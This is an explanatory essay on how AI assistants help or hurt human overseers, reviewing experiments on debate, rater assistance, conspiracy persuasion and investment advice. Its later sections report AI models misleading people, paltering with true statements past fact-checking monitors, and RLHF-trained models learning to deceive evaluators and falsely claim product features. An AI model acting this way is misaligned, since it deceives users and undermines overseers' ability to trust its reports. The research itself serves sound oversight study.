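The AI that gave answers sharply reduced three of the biases but tripled the fourth, the decoy effect. BIT's own trials of Pip suggest why. Without the decoy, Pip could describe the $125 bundle as a "price anchor" and steer people toward the cheap option. With the decoy, it correctly explained that the print-only offer pushes people toward the bundle, but then called the bundle the most logical choice on a direct comparison, which is the comparison a decoy is meant to prompt. Pip could name the bias and still show it, much like the people who watched the training video in Morewedge and colleagues' experiment.

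The reflective AI had no significant effect on the four biases, but it did make people's moral answers more consistent. BIT thinks the AI may have led people to notice what the two trolley cases have in common. Greater consistency isn't necessarily an improvement because, as BIT acknowledges, a follower of Kant would see a moral difference between switching a track and using a man's body to stop a train.

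### Who finished

Random assignment makes groups similar at the start of an experiment, but they can become less similar if people drop out. Pip took up to ten seconds to reply, and the groups that had to write to it took nearly ten minutes to finish, compared with six minutes for the group without AI. The share of people who finished was 94% in the group without AI, 83% in the group that could click for help, 70% in the group with AI shown and 65% in the reflective group.

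Those who stayed were younger on average, less likely to have a job and more likely to have an above-median income. They were probably also more patient. If patient people are less prone to bias, the groups with compulsory AI would look less biased even if Pip had no effect.

BIT therefore calculated a worst case. It removed people from the groups with less dropout until dropout was equal across groups, choosing the people whose removal would change the result most. In that worst case, some of the effects in each scenario could shrink substantially or even reverse.

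The worst case is extreme, and the largest effects probably hold despite the dropouts. When BIT included everyone who answered a given question, even those who later quit, the AI still narrowed the sunk-cost gap by 13 points and the outcome-bias gap by 19. The trolley result is more doubtful because the effect was moderate and the reflective group had the most dropouts.

### Better reasoning or a borrowed answer

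A smaller gap doesn't show that people reasoned better. The gap would have been zero if Pip had persuaded every taxi driver to take the route that was slower on average and had a 15% risk of lateness, regardless of how the last trip went. By BIT's measure, outcome bias would have been eliminated.

BIT's regression results suggest that people largely adopted Pip's answers, which were good in this scenario. After a missed flight, the share choosing the worse route fell from about 65% without AI to 31% with AI shown. It also fell after a successful trip, from about 33% to 20%, even though there was no bad outcome to overreact to. On the births question, people who had seen the number 100 gave a median estimate of 589 without AI and roughly 8,800 with it. A few may have worked that out from the size of the population, but most probably got it from Pip.

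The two explanations differ on what should happen once the AI is gone. Someone who has learned to ignore sunk costs should ignore them in the next problem too, but someone who only took the AI's answer would have learned nothing to apply there. BIT tested this by taking Pip away and giving everyone two new problems. One asked how likely they were to see a film with terrible reviews, when they either had or hadn't already paid for a ticket. The other offered gym memberships with or without a decoy. The groups did not differ significantly in either bias.

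This result fits the borrowed-answer explanation better, but the test was limited. Anchoring and outcome bias, where the benefits had been largest, had no follow-up. Pip had made people do worse on the decoy task, so there was no benefit to carry over. Only the cinema ticket task could have shown a lasting benefit, and even if people had learned something from one short conversation, the effect might have been too small to detect. The reflective AI, which was meant to support people's own thinking, had no detectable lasting effect either.

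A second experiment from 2025 also found no advantage for reflection. Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Improves Decision-Making*, had 434 people make decisions before and after a single exchange with ChatGPT. With a standard prompt, ChatGPT reduced the effect of biases in every scenario. The researchers expected a prompt designed to induce reflection to strengthen that effect, but it did not. Since everyone answered before the exchange, the design resembles a forced first answer, and the gains don't depend on comparing groups from which different people may have dropped out. But people might have changed some answers just because they had a second chance, and since they decided right after the exchange, the experiment can't show whether they learned something or just adopted ChatGPT's answer.

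Reflection may have had little effect because the questions were too general. BIT's Pip could ask people what felt most important about a problem, which gives them about as much direction as Lord and colleagues' instruction to be fair. A question such as "Would you still choose the hotel if you had paid nothing?" would be closer to considering the opposite. For the reviewer, a similar question is "What happens if the customer claims a second refund?" It leads her to a test she can run herself, without giving her a verdict.

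If the assistant is usually right, a reviewer who copies its answers will still approve fewer broken changes than she would alone. But she will miss whatever the assistant misses, because her approval adds no independent check. To find out whether she is copying, her employer can have her record one verdict before she sees the assistant's and a final one afterward. The employer can then compare d′ for her first verdicts, her final verdicts and the assistant's verdicts on changes whose defects are already known. If she is using the advice well, her final verdicts should be better than her first ones, and she should reject the advice more often when it is wrong than when it is right.

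## AI assistants for people who judge AI output

The people in BIT's experiment were making their own choices, whereas an overseer has to decide whether an AI's answer is right, possibly with help from the same model that wrote it. Average accuracy is not enough to tell whether that help is good. Bridgers (2024) explained in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about Google DeepMind's research, that an assistant can make raters more accurate overall and still make them less accurate than they would be alone whenever the assistant is wrong.

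### Arguments for both answers

Before the experiment with online research, Recchia and colleagues ran one in which 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that few people know. Each question had two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each was to be correct, discussed the question with the chatbot GPT-3.5 and then gave a new estimate. They knew that the chatbot was usually right, and its answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

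Before the chat, half the participants read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. This makes people consider the opposite without relying on them to think of the objections.

The researchers measured belief in log-odds, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. People who had read both arguments moved toward the chatbot's answer by 1.07 on average, and the others moved by 1.60. Someone who started at 50% would end at 74% after the smaller shift and 83% after the larger one.

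The arguments did not significantly raise accuracy. People who read them got 73% of the questions right, compared with 69% for those who hadn't. Anyone who accepted all the chatbot's answers would have gotten 75%. The arguments helped on the questions where the chatbot was wrong, but that finding comes from an exploratory analysis with only one such question per person.

If the arguments had made people better at telling the chatbot's good answers from its bad ones, they should have reduced people's trust more when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues tested for this and found no significant difference. People who read both arguments seem to have raised their threshold for trusting the chatbot in general. Lower trust helps on the quarter of questions where the chatbot is wrong and should do some harm on the rest.

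The Brier score, where lower is better, was worse with the arguments (0.376) than without them (0.329). This decline didn't show up in accuracy, probably because accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a person ends up. Someone who gives the correct answer a 74% chance instead of 83% still counts as right, but gets a worse Brier score. However, the experiment was too small to rule out some gain in discrimination, and people did judge more of the chatbot's errors correctly without a detectable loss of accuracy elsewhere.

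Participants overcame a wrong answer from the chatbot in 72 of 192 cases. In 40 of these, they caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the chatbot simply gave the right answer during the conversation. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or against a model whose errors are consistent with each other.

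### Questions for the judge to research

In their second experiment, which included online research, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, and the freelancers spent about 20 minutes checking each one. Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For example, when one Lojban translation depended on the difference between crying and screaming, the list included an instruction to look up the two verbs.

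People with the list got 73% of the questions right and people without it got 74%, even though the list looks like ideal help for an overseer because it directs her to evidence without giving her a verdict. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers also paid a bonus for right answers.

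The lists may have contained too many unhelpful questions. Experts examined the lists for the answers GPT-4 had gotten wrong and thought each list included at least one question likely to lead a layperson in the right direction. But often fewer than half the questions on a list were helpful, and a participant with 20 minutes could easily spend that time on the unhelpful ones.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more encouraging 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model beat both the model and people working alone. On the study's factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that successful participants used their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question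 the person can.

Both experiments used models from 2023. Current models are right more often, so people have even more reason to defer to them and fewer errors to learn from. In the version they published in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues say their results apply only to the simple methods they tested and reveal little about the prospects of scalable oversight in general.

### Debate against a single adviser

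Most experiments on debate compare it with a single AI or human adviser who argues for an answer chosen by the experimenters, which is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and judges were more accurate after a debate than after consulting one adviser. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the errors with human advisers arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent would have had a reason to point out that evidence.

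Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong opinions. They screened 650 people and chose 34 whose views on COVID-19 matched the scientific mainstream and 34 skeptics. These judges decided whether claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They gave a first verdict, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and gave a final verdict. They could ask questions, and the AI systems had scientific sources to cite.

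| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| **Mainstream judges, debate** | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| **Mainstream judges, single adviser** | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| **Skeptical judges, debate** | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| **Skeptical judges, single adviser** | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by seven points in both groups. The single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate, and their final accuracy was significantly lower than after debate. Among skeptics, the difference between debate and the adviser was not significant.

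Much of debate's advantage came from judges keeping verdicts that were already right. Mainstream judges switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. Debate also seems to have made judges better at telling true claims from false ones, rather than just more inclined to favor one answer, since the correlation between their final verdicts and the truth was 0.41 after debate and 0.20 after a single adviser.

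But an adviser who argues for a falsehood half the time is a weak baseline for debate. Rahman and colleagues' results for each type of session show that judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser argue for the truth and 37% of the time after hearing one argue for a falsehood. If judges behaved the same way however reliable the adviser was, an adviser who was right about 70% of the time would do as well as debate, and a more reliable one would do better. The case for debate is therefore strongest when an overseer has no good reason to trust the adviser, which is also when oversight matters most.

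### A trial with a newer model

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o. They collected 507 human judgments about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Each participant judged one dispute between two specific statements, one of which fitted the false belief.

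Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant improvement, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between the final accuracies could also be due to chance. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

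Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of debate transfers to related questions that weren't debated. For instance, after a debate about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, they might ask the judge about a crash in 2000. If the debate had corrected the judge's general belief, she should have gotten the new question right too. Judges got 58.4% of these questions right, almost the same as for the debated questions, and the researchers take this as a sign of transfer. But 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, and the true difference in accuracy between the two kinds of question could be as large as 15 points, so it remains unclear whether the benefit transfers.

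Confidence was a better sign of accuracy among these judges than among the developers who missed silent defects. Of the judges who had seen a debate on the question they were answering, 61% were right, but among the 28% who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right.

Pooling judges' verdicts helped more than having the judges talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it. In another condition, judges discussed the debate with each other, which added nothing to their gains from the debate itself. Debate helped AI judges less reliably, improving some models' verdicts and making others' worse, so a developer can't assume that a method that works for human judges will still work when a model replaces them.

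AI companies don't appear to depend on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI lab using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

### What the rater should see

Google DeepMind has studied a simpler scheme, often called rater assistance, which gives the rater an AI assistant. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the main risk, which is that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

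*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested which kinds of help cause this by asking raters whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker ran 50 times on each sentence. In each run, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

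The AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right on 71.3%. Using the raters' majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried to improve people's judgments on the difficult sentences, where the assistant was less accurate than people were. They compared one group of raters who had no help with nine groups that saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. Each group had about 72 raters. The table compares the main versions with no help.

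| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Search results** | No clear change | No clear change |
| **Search results and selected quotations** | Better | No clear change |
| **Verdict alone** | Better | No clear change |
| **Verdict and confidence** | Better | Worse |
| **Quotations, reasoning and verdict** | Better | Worse |
| **Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence** | Better | Worse |
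| **Two opposing cases (debate)** | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict together with something that made it more convincing. The full explanation helped most when the AI was right, raising accuracy from 71% to about 86%, but it reduced accuracy enough when the AI was wrong that overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Showing the AI's confidence level didn't prevent over-reliance either, even though it was fairly well calibrated and was low in the cases raters saw.

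Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and changed little when the AI was wrong (from 61.5% to 64.0%). This looks like better discrimination, because raters benefited when the AI was right without being misled when it was wrong. The quotations may also have been sound in some cases where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. The fact-checker's task was to find the truth, though, so the experiment can't show what would happen if an assistant chose quotations to support one side.

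Debate avoided over-reliance but gave raters no measurable benefit, unlike in the trials by Rahman and Carro. Jain and colleagues point out that their model had no training in arguing both sides, and that raters may have ignored the text because there was twice as much of it as in any other version. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these raters could search the web for that information themselves.

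For the billing reviewer, these results favor an assistant that shows her the refund calculation and the output of a test with two partial refunds, but not its own verdict. She still has to choose a good test and read the result correctly. The mathematical guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* depend on the corresponding error rates, which are how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Her employer could estimate both rates by planting defects.

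### Practice changes the result

In a follow-up, Jain and colleagues gave quotations to a larger group of raters and combined their majority verdicts with the AI's. Overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone. Few experiments have produced a team that is more accurate than either member alone when the AI is the stronger one. However, people from the earlier rounds could take part again, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may explain some of the improvement. They also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which may have inflated the result.

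A third round suggests that practice matters a great deal. By then, raters working without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% at the start. Quotations no longer gave raters a significant advantage on the difficult sentences, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly worse. Weaker raters may have left the pool, so practice might not account for the whole rise. An employer who tests an assistant on new staff can't assume that it will still help them a few months later.

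### A wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried to extend this approach beyond fact-checking. Its 1,886 questions also covered expert knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception, and the AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. Dividing the work by confidence raised accuracy only slightly this time, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%. The model's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, so it was little help in identifying which questions needed a person. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

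On the questions where the AI was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, less than one question behind them on a 122-question test. People improved by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. As in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, seeing more than one answer didn't reliably help people find the AI's errors.

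Xu and colleagues also had the AI break each question into smaller ones and leave the parts it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 10 to 25 points on three sets of questions, though none had more than about 30 questions. It made no difference on deception, which is a serious limitation for auditors of AI systems. The researchers think the AI broke down the topic of the conversation, when people needed help deciding whether one speaker was deceiving the other.

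Two other results show how much depends on the task. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2024 to find bugs in AI-written code, outperformed individual people, but Jain and colleagues report that people working with it did no better than it did alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an AI assistant helped people check court cases that a plaintiff can win because the defendant never responded. Reviewers accepted some of the assistant's bad recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its good advice than they lost from the bad. They were checking cases against a list of specific requirements, which may be easier than judging an AI's answer as a whole.

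### AI feedback for peer reviewers

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, during peer review for the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive AI feedback. The reviewers were judging research papers rather than AI output, but the trial shows how AI critiques affect evaluators whose verdicts have real consequences.

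A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the feedback. It looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It had no access to the reviewer's scores and did not suggest new criticisms. For example, it might ask a reviewer who called a paper's experiments unconvincing to name a better test. Only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see the feedback, and the reviewer was free to ignore it.

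Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Two AI researchers compared original and revised versions without knowing which was which and preferred the revision in 89 of 100 cases. This result overstates the typical benefit, because Thakkar and colleagues chose these cases from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Authors wrote 6% longer replies when their reviewer was in the feedback group.

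Average changes in score did not differ significantly between the two groups. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, which was also not a significant difference. With this many papers, the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about three extra acceptances per hundred.

AI assistants may affect verdicts more when they help write the reviews. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson (2025) found that AI-assisted reviews at the previous year's conference raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. Reviewers in that study were not randomly assigned AI help, so the two studies are not directly comparable. Still, commenting on how a reviewer explains her judgment seems less likely to change that judgment than helping her write the review.

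The ICLR trial can't show whether the feedback made decisions better, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance. Organizers might be able to measure whether feedback makes decisions more consistent. In 2014, the NeurIPS conference had two independent committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the acceptance decisions. Organizers could repeat that experiment with and without AI feedback.

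But more agreement wouldn't necessarily mean better judgment. In a tiny feasibility study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original ICLR ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish an effect, but a shared critique could produce this kind of agreement by anchoring everyone to the same opinion. To tell anchoring from a real reduction in noise, the organizers would need to give each committee feedback from a different AI system.

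## How the same AI dialogue can correct or mislead

A shared critique might anchor a whole group of reviewers by accident, but an assistant's maker could also steer them on purpose. Overseers would be safer if assistants were less persuasive when arguing against the truth than when arguing for it. The most direct evidence comes from a group of researchers who used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories and, later, into them.

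### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Psychologists have often assumed that evidence does little to change the minds of conspiracy believers, because the theories meet needs such as certainty or control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that the evidence had been too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people may believe the same one for different reasons, so a standard rebuttal can miss the points that convinced them.

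The experiments involved 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory in her own words and gave her evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into a short statement, and she rated her confidence in that statement from 0 to 100. The model then received her reasons and rating, with an instruction to persuade her that the theory was wrong. They exchanged three rounds of messages over about eight minutes. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

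In the first experiment, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did, and people lost about a fifth of their original confidence. Afterward, 27% of them rated their theory below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. A second experiment, with slightly different questions, found a smaller effect of 12.3 points.

The effect also lasted. When the researchers followed up with people from the first experiment after ten days and again after two months, their belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. Even if the 14% who didn't complete the follow-up had all gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

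Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered fell by about 3 points. That might be because people had learned to weigh evidence better, or just because they had become more doubtful about conspiracy theories in general.

People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, so they may have been deferring to a machine. But according to the ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, later studies found that the facts in the model's replies accounted for most of the effect, which persisted when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

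An overseer's assistant could use the same approach. It would ask the billing reviewer why she thinks the refund change is safe and respond to her reason with evidence. Her answer would tell the assistant what she is thinking, whereas the honest expert in Irving and Askell's failed debate didn't know what the judge was thinking. But a dishonest assistant could ask her the same question and use her answer to mislead her.

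### Talking people into one

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, ran three experiments with a total of 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the analysis included only people who rated their theory between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a conversation in which the language model GPT-4o argued either for or against the theory. They chose undecided people because committed believers and skeptics differ in many other ways, which would have made the two kinds of conversation hard to compare.

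The table shows the average change in belief, in points.

| | Model argued for the theory | Model argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o with safeguards removed** | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| **Standard GPT-4o** | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| **Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims** | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the model misled people about as effectively as it corrected them. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference, since the standard model argued for a conspiracy theory as readily as the version without safeguards.

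In the first experiment, the corrective conversations produced more large changes in belief than the misleading ones, a difference that the averages don't show. When the model argued against their theory, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points, compared with 8% when it argued for it. The misleading conversations produced more small shifts. They seem to have convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while the corrective ones led a smaller number to give theirs up almost entirely.

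People's impressions of the conversations mostly favored the misleading assistant, so such impressions would be a poor way for an overseer to recognize one. People said the model arguing for the conspiracy gave them more new information (6.2 on a ten-point scale, against 5.1 for the corrective model). They also rated its arguments stronger and its manner more collaborative, and thought the two models were about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading ones.

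Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading model seemed friendlier because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so it affirmed their judgment while the corrective model challenged it. An assistant that points out a reviewer's mistakes will often have the same disadvantage. If an employer tried two assistants and kept the one that reviewers found more helpful, it could easily reject the one that corrects their mistakes.

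Participants in these conversations had a harder time checking claims than a code reviewer would. Someone who heard about secret government documents had no quick way to test the claim, whereas the billing reviewer can run two partial refunds and look at the balance. But she will only do that if she thinks of it, and an assistant can influence what she thinks of.

### Misleading people with true statements

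In the third experiment, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. An AI fact-checker then scored every factual claim from 0 to 100. Without the instruction, the model's claims had averaged 77 when it argued for a theory and 89 when it argued against one. With the instruction, they averaged 90 and 91, so the model had largely stopped making false claims.

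The instruction barely affected the model's ability to correct people, but it cut the average rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.8. This suggests that restricting a model to the truth weakens its arguments for false claims more than its arguments for true ones.

Part of the benefit came from the model not following its instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was told to promote the theory, it didn't really do so. Often it began by supporting the theory but argued against it as it laid out accurate facts, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. Taking them out of the average leaves a rise of about 8 points in the rest. The paper says that the instruction reduced the model's effectiveness by 67% in the remaining conversations, but its averages imply that about 67% was left.

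The 8-point figure better reflects the risk from a maker determined to mislead people, who would choose a model that stays on task. By that measure, a model using almost entirely accurate claims kept about two-thirds of its power to mislead. Accuracy didn't prevent misleading in the other experiments either. In the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment and 9.7 in the second.

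Paltering means misleading someone with statements that are each true. A palterer emphasizes facts that suggest a false conclusion, leaves out the context that would correct it, or puts two true statements side by side so that they seem connected. For example, a financial adviser might say that a fund has had strong returns without mentioning how risky it is.

The billing reviewer's assistant could palter, which means misleading her with true statements, about the refund change. It might tell her that the change passes all the automatic tests, that its author added new tests for partial refunds, and that no customer has complained about a refund this year. She would probably conclude that someone had tested the case of two partial refunds on one invoice, although nobody had and the assistant never said so.

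A fact-checker that examines one claim at a time would approve all three statements, because the only falsehood is the conclusion the reviewer draws herself. Suppose ten facts bear on whether the change is safe, and four suggest it is while six suggest it isn't. An assistant that reports only the four favorable facts gets a perfect score for accuracy, but the reviewer goes wrong because she takes them as a fair sample of the evidence. To catch the problem, a checker would have to find the other six facts, which means redoing much of the review.

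Checking only for omissions wouldn't work either, because every useful summary leaves things out. A checker would have to judge whether the missing facts would have changed the reader's conclusion, which is close to Noggle's test of proportion. Costello and colleagues expect paltering to be a problem for both human fact-checkers and automated monitors that look for deception by AI systems.

### Undoing the damage

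After the pro-conspiracy conversations, the researchers gave participants a notice that the AI might have misled them and asked questions to check that they had understood it. Participants then had a second conversation, in which another copy of the model identified and corrected the false claims they had heard.

Belief fell by 17.7 points in the first experiment, to about 6 points below its starting level. With the standard model, it fell by 14.6 points, to about 3 points below its starting level. So people had not become attached to their new beliefs, at least not within half an hour.

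A misled overseer would usually be harder to correct than these participants, who got their correction immediately and knew that the first conversation had been deceptive. The correction also worked by rebutting specific false claims, and an assistant that misleads with true statements may not have made any. Because everyone received the correction, the experiment can't show whether a false belief would have lasted two months, as the true ones did in the original study by Costello and colleagues.

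It is also unclear whether the second conversation improved anyone's judgment. Participants moved about 14 points one way and 18 points the other, depending on which side the most recent chatbot took. They ended up closer to the truth, but so would someone who follows the latest persuasive speaker.

### A choice with a right answer

An experiment on investment is closer to the decisions overseers make than conspiracy beliefs are, because participants had to choose between two options and one was always better. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a team at the University of Bayreuth had people invest in a virtual stock index over six periods. Investors first decided how much to put in per period, between 15 and 100 units of play money that the researchers later converted into pounds. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index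 but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

What an investor ends up with is proportional to

(payment − commission) × (1 − final fee)

An investor who pays in 45 units each time gets 43 × 0.91, or 39.1, from fund A and 39 × 0.97, or 37.8, from fund B. With payments of 100, fund A gives 89.2 and fund B gives 91.2. Fund A is better for payments up to 66, and fund B for larger ones. The index multiplies both results by the same amount, so the worse fund leaves the investor with less money however the market moves. But the choice looks like a trade-off, and only 63.7% of investors without advice chose the better fund.

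Other investors could consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers told it to promote one of the funds, chosen at random, without suggesting any arguments or tactics. When they simply asked it which fund was better, it picked the right one 99% of the time. Some investors instead consulted a human who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund. The table shows the percentage of investors who chose the better fund.

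| Source of advice | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral chatbot** | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| **Bank's chatbot** | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| **Layperson** | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| **Professional financial adviser** | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Both chatbots were significantly more effective than laypeople at steering investors toward either fund. Professionals came closer to the chatbots, but that comparison is less certain because only 200 investors consulted a professional.

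The chatbot could mislead even investors who chose well on their own. Among those who paid in more than 66 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one. Good advice helped most among the investors who did worst alone. Of those who paid in less, 28.1% chose the better fund without advice, and 74.4% did when the chatbot gave good advice.

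The study included the bank's chatbot to test disclosure. Investors who used it knew that it came from their bank, and that the participant playing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on which fund they chose. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make investors more skeptical, but the bank's chatbot was just as influential as the neutral one. When the chatbots promoted the worse fund, their results differed by less than a point, though the data are also consistent with disclosure having a protective effect of up to about 9 points.

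However, the disclosure revealed only that the bank had an interest in investors' choice, not which fund it wanted them to pick, so they couldn't tell whether or in which direction to correct for that interest. An investor who knew that the bank earned more from fund A might have checked the case for fund A more carefully. The experiment therefore shows that a general statement about a conflict of interest offers little protection, but not that all disclosure is useless.

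The results also show how a biased assistant could pass an ordinary evaluation. Suppose a chatbot promoted the worse fund to one investor in five and the better fund to everyone else. If people responded as they did here, about 77% would choose the better fund, compared with 64% without advice. Evaluators who looked only at average accuracy would find the assistant useful, even if it promoted the worse fund in every case its maker cared about.

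### Why an assistant might learn to mislead

The researchers in these experiments told the chatbots which side to take. An assistant might also learn to mislead people without such an instruction if its training rewards it for winning their approval.

Suppose the billing assistant earns a reward whenever the reviewer accepts its recommendation. It can earn more by being right more often or by making her more willing to accept whatever it recommends, and it gets the same reward either way. This gives it an incentive to influence people, in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Rewarding it for high helpfulness ratings wouldn't solve the problem, because people in the conspiracy experiments gave better ratings to the model that misled them.

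In an influential early test, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with RLHF to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work after the training than before it, although the share that was correct barely changed. They accepted 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

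Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in this experiment. In the reading task, the training software had cut the passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model wasn't given the passages, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. When the critics supplied the full passages and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

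They repeated only one of the three training setups and did not rerun the tests with human judges, so they haven't refuted the whole paper. The flaws they found in the programming task were milder. Wen's team considers the limited information a realistic part of human evaluation. But the reading results are weak evidence about ordinary training, because a model that can't find the right answer can only learn to sound convincing.

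Chandna and colleagues consider the incentive to manipulate clear in theory, and they say that it has already affected commercial systems trained on user feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) had already found in simulations that models trained on users' ratings could develop manipulative strategies that standard evaluations might not detect.

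Overseers are most vulnerable to being misled when the model knows something they can't see. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this situation in a virtual shop, where an AI assistant could look up some or all of a product's features but the customer saw only the price. The researchers used small models trained with RLHF to maximize customers' immediate satisfaction. Before this training, the assistant claimed that a product had the desired feature in 11.8% of cases where it knew the feature was missing. Afterward, it did so in 67.9%. When it had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

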